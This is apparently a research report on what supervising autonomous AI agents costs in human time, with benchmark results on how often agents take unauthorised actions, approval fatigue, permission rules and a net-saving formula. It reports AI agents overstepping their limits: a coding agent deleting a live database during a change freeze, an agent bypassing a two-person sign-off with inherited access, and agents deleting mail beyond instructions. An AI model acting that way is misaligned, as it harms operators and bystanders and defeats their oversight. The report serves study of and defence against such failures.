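# Supervising autonomous AI agents: what it costs in human time and when operators restrict or end a deployment

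## What supervising an AI agent means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on files, accounts, websites or other software. People use agents to write and run code, sort mail, book travel and pay for goods. The operator of an agent is the person or organisation that deploys it, sets its permissions and is responsible for what it does. A run is one period of delegated work, from the operator's instruction to the result. Supervising an agent means setting its limits, approving its steps, watching it, checking its work and correcting its mistakes. The supervision cost is the human time this takes, which counts against the hours the operator hoped to save.

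Operators range from large software firms to people who have connected an assistant to a private mailbox. Many are "non-expert operators", which in this report means people who have no technical training and cannot read the agent's commands, logs or code.

### Acting instead of answering

An AI agent carries out actions itself, while a chatbot that only answers leaves them to its user. If a chatbot drafts an insulting letter, the letter goes nowhere until somebody sends it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on how people work with AI assumed that the system recommends or generates something and the user then judges it and decides what to do with it.

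Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied 695 publicly reported incidents, and three of their examples differ in whether the people affected could intervene. In February 2023 a journalist spent two hours with Microsoft's Bing chatbot while it declared its love for him, but he could close the window. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards. In the same year Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took one of the company's cloud services offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours, which affected people who had never dealt with the agent.

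There is no sharp line between a chatbot and an agent. Wang and colleagues sort systems by how much work they do between points of human involvement, and the same model can fall at either end depending on how someone sets it up. They conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo when something goes wrong depends on the setup as well as the model. Their evidence comes from incident databases that rely on press coverage, so it is better evidence of what forms failure takes than of how common each form is.

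### Where an agent's permissions come from

An agent needs access to act. Often the operator signs in to a service and approves a connection, and the service issues a token, a string of characters that works as a key to the account. Sometimes the operator gives the agent a password or similar credential directly. An agent that runs on the operator's own computer can commonly open, change or delete anything the operator's login permits. A single connection also tends to allow several kinds of action, so one that lets an agent read mail may also let it send and delete mail.

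An agent is limited both by what the software lets it do and by what the operator has authorised, and these limits rarely coincide. For example, an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to. Conventional business software sets permissions in advance, so that a clerk's account can open invoices but cannot approve them. An agent, however, receives much of its authority in ordinary sentences, which *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as inherently ambiguous and dependent on context. An action is unauthorised if the operator neither allowed it nor would have allowed it, even if the result is good.

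The gap was widest in the Kiro outage. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off that Amazon required for changes to live systems. Joint guidance issued in May by CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies also names privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than intended, among the new risks of agents. Practice in this area is still unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, was still proposing a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

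### Wrong outputs, bad results and unauthorised actions

Zhang and colleagues begin with a woman called Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has also archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks the mailbox at once and finds that the archived threads were low-priority and the deleted emails were promotions, so she has lost nothing important.

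Small changes to the story produce different kinds of failure. If the agent had deleted nothing but had put a client's contract on its list of messages to delete, the list would have been a wrong output, and Emily could have spotted the contract and kept it. If she had told the agent to delete all promotions, and one of them held a voucher she wanted, the agent would have done what she authorised, but the result would have been bad. The agent acted outside its authority only in the original story, where the result was fine.

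Press accounts of agents "going rogue" tend to treat these as the same. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts Anthropic's trial of its Claude model as the manager of an office vending machine. The trial was in large part a case of authorised actions with bad results. Anthropic had told the agent to stock items, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. Because it was authorised to set prices, a permission check on each price change would have found nothing wrong, though a spending limit or a weekly look at the accounts might have helped.

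An unauthorised action can matter to an operator even if it does no damage. Zhang and colleagues cite the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under that law, an agent must stay within the scope that the principal grants, and exceeding it is a breach regardless of the outcome. The concern is also practical, because Emily's agent could have deleted anything in the mailbox, and nothing in her instruction explains why it stopped at promotions. She also answers to her employer for what happens there. Some operators in her position regret having delegated at all (delegation regret), even when they have no complaint about the work.

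It can be hard to tell whether an agent exceeded its authority, even with a full record of what it did. In one of the study's test tasks, a user asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer and the AI model that judged the runs both had a record of exactly what was sent. The reviewer judged that the extra details went beyond the request, while the model classified them as harmless context.

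### Four points of supervision

An operator can intervene before a run, at a decision within it, throughout it, or after it.

Supervision starts with limits on what the agent can do. If Emily had given the agent read-only access to her mailbox, it could not have deleted anything, however it interpreted her request. Such a limit takes some thought to set up and little afterwards. It doesn't work when the task requires the risky permission. For example, an agent that has to send invoices needs permission to send them.

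Approval means that a person reviews what the agent proposes before it acts. The operator may approve a plan for the whole run or answer permission prompts, which are software requests to approve a single action before the agent takes it. Emily would have learned that the agent had moved from suggesting to deleting if she had received a prompt to approve the deletion of fourteen messages. Approving a plan takes only one decision, but it covers only what the plan mentions. Prompts cover each action, but operators pay less attention after a long series of routine ones (approval fatigue).

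Watching means following the screen or the log while the agent works and being able to stop it. An operator who watches a whole run spends as long on it as the agent does, and may still not react in time to stop a deletion. Attention also drifts when nothing goes wrong. The incidents Wang and colleagues collected include cases in which supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected.

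Emily checked the agent's work afterwards. This kind of check can find any action that left a trace, but some of those actions can't be reversed. A deleted email may still be in the trash folder, while a sent one is already in somebody else's inbox. The check also has to cover what the agent did, not just what it delivered. Reading Emily's list of suggestions would not have revealed the deletions, even if the list had been perfect.

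Wang and colleagues observe that, in practice, people often have to either approve every step an agent takes or let it run to the end and rely entirely on reading its report afterwards. They argue that users need controls between these two options.

### How often agents overstep

The most direct measurement comes from AuthorizationBench, a test published in October 2026 by Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. It is based on 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, drawn from forums, news reports, policy documents and research. For each case, the researchers wrote down the instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which specific actions the agent had no authority to take. They turned the cases into working simulations, then created 242 more by varying the setting, the stakes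 or the source of pressure. The resulting 286 tasks cover ten fields, including office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

Every task contains something that might lead the agent to take a forbidden action. It may be a vague instruction, an old instruction that no longer applies, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In 118 of the tasks, it is malicious text planted by a third party. The agent is always technically able to take the forbidden action, but it can also finish the task without doing so.

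The group ran each task with four models, each at a low and a high setting for reasoning effort (roughly, how much the model thinks before acting). They repeated this in three harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it: OpenHands, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. There were 6,864 runs in total. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the record of each run and judged separately whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had taken a forbidden action. A human reviewer labelled 100 of the runs without seeing those verdicts and agreed with 97 of the judgments about forbidden actions.

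Agents took at least one unauthorised action in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ran from 10.5% for the best combination of model, setting and harness to 26.6% for the worst. Pooled over the three harnesses, the figures of Zhang and colleagues for each model are:

| Model | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 16.2% | 19.6% |
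| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 24.1% | 23.2% |

More reasoning helped one model and hurt another, and the overall rate hardly moved.

Operators cannot rely on task completion as a sign that an agent took only authorised actions. Among the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed the task, 19.1% contained an unauthorised action, almost exactly the overall rate. Agents also did not reliably hold back when the forbidden action would do direct harm. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether that action was directly harmful, the rates of unauthorised action were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be chance. This gives some reason to treat a harmless overstep like the one in Emily's inbox as a warning about harmful ones. In 87 matched pairs, ordinary pressures led to unauthorised actions more often than malicious text did, in 23.5%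 of runs compared with 17.6%.

Agents took unauthorised actions in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before completing the task, against 21.6% of other runs. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that asking caused the difference, and they say that studies with real users would be needed first. The agent contacted the user in 313 of the runs with an unauthorised action, but in 214 of these it did so only after its first unauthorised action.

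Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what the user authorised in one of them. This estimate applies to tasks like theirs, which differ from most ordinary tasks. All 286 were derived from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and each contains a pressure to do so again, whereas much everyday work contains none. The test also removed most of the supervision an operator might provide. The researchers deliberately left access controls open, and they scripted the simulated user as a busy professional who did not watch the agent and replied only when it made contact. The 19.2% therefore measures how well agents restrain themselves under pressure when nobody else restrains them.

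Other features of the design could make the figure too low. The judge checked only for the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it didn't count other ways an agent overstepped. Runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the figure also excludes problems that arise over days of delegated work.

An average also hides how unevenly the failures are distributed. The group ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, setting and harness. In 24.3% of the pairings of agent and task, at least one of the three runs contained an unauthorised action. If each run had carried an independent risk of about 19%, the figure would have been near 47%. Particular agents probably take unauthorised actions on particular tasks repeatedly, while most pairings cause no trouble. An operator with a few recurring tasks could therefore see a rate well above the average or close to zero.

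Figures from actual deployments do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Incident databases record failures but not the number of runs that went well. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a September survey in which most of the UK firms surveyed said that an agent's misbehaviour had affected their business or customers, but the figure comes from Dataiku, a vendor of AI software, and counts firms rather than runs. Measuring the failure rate would require a random sample of real runs and someone to compare each record with what the operator had asked for.

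## Measuring the time supervision takes

An agent saves its operator time only if supervising it and fixing its mistakes takes less time than doing the work by hand. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own. Operators can check whether this has happened to them by recording how long they spend on supervision and repairs. Published research offers only partial help. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, notes that researchers are only beginning to explore how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

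### Keeping a ledger

A supervision ledger records, for each task, the minutes people spend because an agent is doing the work. It has six entries: set-up, approvals, watching, checking, correcting and interruption. The table below gives invented values for an imaginary small firm whose agent answers suppliers' questions about invoices.

| Entry | What it covers | Invented example | Minutes per task |
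|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Connecting accounts, setting permissions, writing instructions, supplying background | 150 minutes, spread over 100 tasks | 1.5 |
| Approvals | Reading and answering permission prompts | Two prompts of half a minute each | 1.0 |
| Watching | Following a run while doing nothing else | One run in ten, for 5 minutes | 0.5 |
| Checking | Reading the result and the record of actions, including time lost to false alarms | Every task | 1.5 |
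| Correcting | Fixing ordinary mistakes, rerunning, finishing the job by hand | One task in ten, for 5 minutes | 0.5 |
| Interruption | Getting back into other work after a prompt | Every second task, for 2 minutes | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 6.0 |

If the firm counted only approvals and checking, the parts that look most like supervision, it would enter 2.5 minutes instead of 6. Firms tend to leave out set-up time because it comes before the first task. They also have to spread it over a realistic number of tasks. If the firm changes its invoicing software after 30 tasks, set-up has taken 5 minutes a task, not 1.5. Time lost to interruption is easy to miss because it shows up as slow progress on other work.

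Operators also tend to leave failed runs and other people's time out of their measurements. A colleague who corrects an agent's wrong reply to a supplier is supervising the agent, even if somebody else deployed it. According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, organisations can count AI licences, prompts and hours saved, but they see far less of the time employees spend correcting outputs, rebuilding context and cleaning up afterwards, because that work has no budget and nobody is responsible for it.

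Time spent watching an agent should count as supervision only when the person can do nothing else, and even then the watching may achieve little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that observing a system in real time can reveal mistakes early, but that users often cannot keep up. The difficulty grows when one person supervises several agents. Entrepreneur's *Workers Are Managing AI Bots* describes a start-up, Daytona, whose 16 engineers oversee an average of about five agents each. In that situation, a prompt from one agent may interrupt the checking of another, and the lost time should be counted toward the agent that sent the prompt.

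Timing these entries is better than estimating them at the end of the week. Paul Leonardi, a management professor who co-wrote Glean's survey, told the Los Angeles Times in *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) that most people don't realise how long they spend working on the tools to get the savings they report. Operators should also time the work done by hand, ideally on a sample of the same tasks. This baseline should include only work that somebody would have done without the agent, so a weekly report that nobody would otherwise have written doesn't count as time saved.

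### The net saving per task

The net saving per task is

M − S − p[dC + (1 − d)L]

M is the minutes the task takes by hand, and S is the supervision minutes from the ledger. The chance that a run contains an unauthorised action is p, and the chance that somebody catches it in time is d. C is the minutes it takes to correct an unauthorised action caught in time, and L is the minutes lost if nobody catches it in time. The ledger's correcting entry covers only ordinary mistakes, so that the time taken by unauthorised actions isn't counted twice.

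Suppose, again with invented values, that M = 30, S = 6, p = 0.05, d = 0.6, C = 45 and L = 300. An unauthorised action then takes up 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 300 = 147 minutes on average. One task in twenty contains such an action, which adds 7.35 minutes to the average task. The agent saves 30 − 6 − 7.35 = 16.65 minutes a task on average.

Now suppose that L, the time lost to a missed action, is 3,000 minutes (50 hours) and nothing else changes. The average time lost to an unauthorised action rises to 1,227 minutes, which is 61.35 minutes when averaged over all tasks, and the operator loses a net 37.35 minutes on each task given to the agent. The operator would break even if L were about 1,130 minutes, or 19 hours.

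A rare unauthorised action can take up more time than everyday supervision. Over 50 tasks, the operator spends 300 minutes on supervision. Those tasks will include, on average, two or three unauthorised actions, one of which goes unnoticed. If the unnoticed action takes up 3,000 minutes, that is ten times as much as all the supervision. The 50 tasks would otherwise have saved about 1,130 minutes, so this one action turns the saving into a net loss of about 31 hours.

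The operator would usually see no sign of this. The chance that 20 tasks in a row contain no missed action is about two in three, and the ledger would then show a clear saving. With L = 3,000, the agent saves time only if fewer than about one task in 130 contains a missed action. The operator would need roughly 400 tasks without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, and some missed actions are discovered only months later. When a single miss would cause a large loss, a good first month is therefore weak evidence that the agent saves time.

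Operators can also use the formula to judge when more checking is worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented values, that an operator doubles supervision to 12 minutes and so catches 90% of unauthorised actions instead of 60%.

| Minutes lost per missed action (L) | Net saving with S = 6, d = 0.6 | Net saving with S = 12, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16.65 | 14.48 |
| 3,000 | −37.35 | 0.98 |

The extra six minutes of supervision are wasted on tasks where a missed action does little harm, but they turn a large loss into a tiny gain where it does serious harm. An operator who supervises every task equally closely is probably checking some too much and others too little.

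M and S come from the ledger, but the other values are harder to find. The AuthorizationBench figure of 19.2% for p is probably too high for ordinary work. At that rate, the agent in the first example would lose about 4 minutes per task instead of saving 16.65.

Operators also can't judge d by how confident they feel. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code, participants were about equally confident across tasks, but the share of defects they detected varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect.

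*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. An agent or an automated check flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. An operator can't take a value for d from these figures, because the study included only failures, an AI model did the labelling, and no people were supervising. The figures do suggest that an operator should count a problem as caught only if the warning led to a repair.

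L is the most uncertain value because it depends on how long real recoveries take, so it makes sense to run the formula with both a low and a high estimate. The formula leaves out anything that can't be measured in minutes, such as a breach of confidence or the software fees. The deletions in Emily's inbox took almost none of her time, so they would barely change the total. Within those limits, an operator can use the formula to compare continuing, restricting and ending a deployment.

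### Pricing each decision

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, published in March, work out the cost of oversight from single decisions rather than whole tasks. They assume that the operator has a rule for which decisions the agent makes alone and which it passes to a person. Put into words, their expected cost per case is:

- the number of decisions, multiplied by the cost of an automatic decision;
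- plus the number of decisions passed to a person, multiplied by the extra cost of a human decision;
- plus the number of wrong decisions that the agent made alone, multiplied by a penalty for each error.

The extra cost of human decisions corresponds roughly to S, and the penalty for errors to p(1 − d)L. Nothing corresponds to M, so the result is a cost, not a saving, and the operator still has to compare it with the cost of doing the work by hand to decide whether the agent is worth having. Nothing corresponds to d for the decisions a person reviews, either. Pal and Bhattacharya treat those decisions as correct, which makes oversight look more effective than it is if reviewers are tired or hurried.

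Their version has the advantage that an organisation can estimate it before deploying anything, from records of how its staff have done the work. They tried this on a public log of 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company. They built a simulated agent from the earlier 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. The agent chose the step that staff had most often taken next, but passed the decision to a person if the situation was rare in the log, if staff had responded to it in too many different ways, or if a lot of money was involved.

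Letting the agent decide alone in more varied situations reduced the number of human decisions from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, but it also reduced the share of cases completed without an unreviewed error from 55.6% to 45.2%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If a human decision takes three minutes (an invented value), the looser rule saves about 3.4 minutes per case and leaves an unreviewed error in roughly one more case in ten. It is then worthwhile only if the harm from each additional case with an error is equivalent to losing less than about 32 minutes of human time.

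An agent that makes over half of its decisions alone can still interrupt a person on nearly every task. Under one version of the rule, the agent could make 53.3% of all decisions alone, but only 7.1% of cases ran from start to finish without a person. Each case involves several decisions, and a single referral interrupts somebody.

The percentages themselves don't apply to current agents. The simulated agent wasn't a language model, and Pal and Bhattacharya counted any action that differed from what staff did next as an error, though some of these differences may have been harmless.

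### What workers report

The most widely quoted figure for supervision time, 6.4 hours a week, comes from the Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026), a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who work mainly on a computer. The respondents also reported that AI saved them about 11 hours a week. Glean, which sponsors the institute, calls the 6.4 hours "botsitting" and attributes 2.3 of them to supplying context, 2.2 to supervising output and 1.7 to debugging mistakes.

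Workers may well have already allowed for supervision when they reported how much time AI saves them. If so, subtracting 6.4 hours from 11 to get a net saving of 4.6 would count supervision twice. The 6.4 hours also leave out part of the set-up. Workers spent 37% of their AI time on botsitting and another 27% on learning tools and building agents. If 37% is 6.4 hours, then 27% is about 4.7 hours, and an operator's total should include at least some of that.

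The survey has other weaknesses as a source for S. The hours are workers' own estimates, and they cover every kind of AI tool, including chatbots that take no actions. Glean's *Workers say AI saves 11 hours a week* dates the survey to December 2025 and January 2026, before several generations of more capable agents. Glean sells a platform that gives AI systems access to a company's internal information, so it benefits commercially from the finding that workers lose hours supplying context. The survey is reasonable evidence that the work around AI takes a lot of time compared with the time AI saves, but it doesn't measure how long supervising an agent takes per task.

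Boston 25 News' *Most workers say getting good work from AI takes as much effort* reports noticeably lower figures from another survey, conducted by the publication Founder Reports and dated October 2026. Of the 2,052 US workers surveyed, all of whom use AI at least weekly, 31.6% spent three hours a week or more on training, overseeing, checking and fixing AI, and 8.4% spent more than ten. Even if everyone else were at the top of their range, the workers who spent more than ten hours would have to average about 24 for the overall average to reach 6.4. The surveys presumably asked different people about different things, which is a reason not to use either average.

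The reported savings vary just as much. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults that is independent of vendors. In the survey, 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly. Only 9% of workers said it saved them eight hours a week or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Glean's average of 11 hours may be accurate for the office workers it surveyed, but most people who use AI at work report saving far less.

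### Who does the checking

Workplace records do not rely on people's memory. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI coding tools. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting.

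Output per developer roughly doubled within ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company filled the gap mainly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
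| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Together, the shares and the growth in volume suggest that people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The developer who uses an agent may see only the time saved, because colleagues do much of the checking. Measuring only the developer's time would miss the doubled load on reviewers. The company also limited its supervision time by reviewing a smaller share of the work, which is a real saving only if the detection rate doesn't fall. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and AI-written changes didn't lead to noticeably more bug fixes. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain.

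AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for their size. This difference can't be counted as supervision time because it includes hours when the request was waiting. It is also only a correlation, since the company chose which requests to label as AI-written. The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, and its reviewers were professional engineers. It shows how review can become the bottleneck, but it doesn't measure the minutes spent on each review or cover people who can't read code.

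Public code projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

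### Equal accuracy, unequal review

Two agents that are equally good at a job can need quite different amounts of supervision. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

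Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. The researchers then applied a simple rule: accept the answer if the confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise send the case to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

They used half the cases to choose the threshold that met a reliability target with the least review, then tested that threshold on the other 375. A threshold qualified only if a cautious statistical estimate of its reliability, not just the measured value, reached the target.

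GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the cases correctly on its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The published figures imply that the answers accepted without review were right about 84% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4. If a review takes ten minutes (an invented value), supervision would average 3.0 minutes a case with Sonnet 5 and 3.9 with GPT-5.4.

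Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases correctly, but did not have anyone review them. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers resolved only 67.7% correctly, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. Under the 90% assumption, no amount of review could make the arrangement more than 90% reliable. The study also counts cases rather than minutes, and the cases a system is least sure of may well take a person longest.

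Comparisons at a single target can mislead, too. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did, yet Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%. Systems tend to state a few round confidence figures, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. The nearest threshold available for Qwen produced much higher reliability than the target required, and so required extra review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case.

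The errors in this study are wrong outputs, so it helps estimate the checking part of S but not p. The difference between the two systems may also be larger or smaller on other work. Measuring it for a different job would take a few hundred past cases with known correct answers, which a hospital or an insurer may have but a person with one mailbox does not.

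## Choosing which actions need approval

Reading every action would use up much of the time an agent saves, so operators have to choose which actions need approval and whether a person or a program decides. They can approve each action themselves, approve a plan at the start, write rules that allow or forbid kinds of action, confine the agent to an isolated environment, or use a classifier, a second AI model that reviews each proposed action and allows or blocks it.

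Agent products often limit how much users can choose which actions need approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that gave them little information and little control.

### Sorting actions by consequence

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. An operator can rarely estimate how likely a single action is to go wrong, but can more easily judge the possible damage, which depends mostly on whether the operator can undo the action and whether it affects other people.

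*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) is based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Participants cared a great deal about whether an action could be reversed, and regarded deleting something they could easily restore as quite different from making a permanent change to a system. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) sorts actions partly by whether they affect only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. The table combines these two ideas and suggests a treatment for each kind of action.

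| | Stays with the operator | Reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Operator can undo it | Editing a draft, archiving mail: let it run and check later | Editing a public web page, sending a meeting invitation: use a narrow rule or a classifier |
| Operator cannot undo it | Permanently deleting files, overwriting the only copy: approve it, or make a backup first | Sending an email, paying a bill, posting in public: approve each one, or allow only known recipients and small amounts |

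Operators can sometimes make an action reversible. A nightly backup lets them restore a deleted file, and a mail program that holds outgoing messages for a few minutes gives them time to cancel one. Each takes a few minutes to set up, and operators can then stop approving every deletion or email individually.

Reading private information doesn't fit the table well. Reading changes nothing, and 98.1% of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Yet 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 58.9% would never give it email or other personal information. An operator can't undo a disclosure, and an agent that can also send messages could pass on what it has read. Deciding on access to private data when connecting the accounts is safer than leaving it to prompts during a run.

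### Approving every action

In Yan's experiment, 34 people who did not work in software approved or refused each of 18 actions that a simulated assistant proposed over a fictional day of email, travel and shopping. On average, each person spent a total of 142 seconds deciding, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, 100 decisions would take about 13 minutes, not counting the time people need to get back to other work.

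Reviewing prompts would be worth the time if people caught the dangerous actions, but approval fatigue makes this unlikely when there are many prompts. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In March, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe.

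Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

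The testers also got worse as prompts accumulated, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may be more careful on their own projects. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real use may look routine. It's hard to say which effect is larger. The drop to 5% could also partly reflect differences between testers, for example if those who answered the most prompts also read them fastest.

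Many prompts are also hard to judge, even when users read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

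People did much better in Yan's experiment, where they blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. They answered only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions were out of bounds, so refusing was normal. The two percentages don't measure the same skill, because many of the actions in Yan's experiment were mild. For instance, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have wanted it to. Still, the contrast suggests that approving each action suits short runs with few, readable prompts and serious consequences.

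### What practitioners read and what they refuse

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of their survey respondents how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How practitioners handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
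| Refuse blanket permission and prefer to answer each time | 22.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people may not notice their attention fading or may not want to admit it. One interviewee said that an agent kept asking for similar permissions and "after that, I stopped caring". Others mentioned deadlines.

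In a survey of practitioners, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. Respondents were more willing to approve actions in a controlled environment (82.2%) or within clearly bounded access (81.3%). More than half (56.1%) would never grant administrator access, and 23.4% would never let an agent delete anything. These priorities largely match the sorting by consequence, but the respondents were volunteers reporting their own behavior.

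Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's work still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. A harmful command may leave no trace in the finished work, as with the deletions in Emily's inbox.

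Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review requests less closely, and they used no more safeguards than others.

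### Approving a plan

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of requests for individual permissions, according to Anthropic. A plan is easier to judge because it connects the steps to a purpose, and it arrives before the user has waited for results. The two rates can't be compared directly as measures of safety, because people reject plans when they dislike the approach or have changed their minds, and Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many rejected plans contained anything dangerous.

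Reading a plan takes longer than answering a prompt, and the plan may leave out the dangerous step. For example, a user might approve an agent's plan to tidy a folder of contracts. If the agent later finds that the folder is full, it might decide to delete the old versions, which the plan didn't mention.

An approved plan protects the operator better if the agent has to stop when it departs from the plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked. Of those developers, 59% wanted the agent to check in when it left the original plan, compared with 34% of the rest. Plan approval suits longer jobs whose steps the agent can foresee. It works less well for open-ended research or for managing a mailbox that receives new messages all day. The plan should name what the agent will send, delete or pay for, because a step like "update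 the records" could cover almost anything.

### Allow and deny rules

A rule determines in advance whether the software allows a kind of action, blocks it or asks the operator each time. This differs from a written instruction to the agent, which the agent may misread or ignore. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from her inbox.

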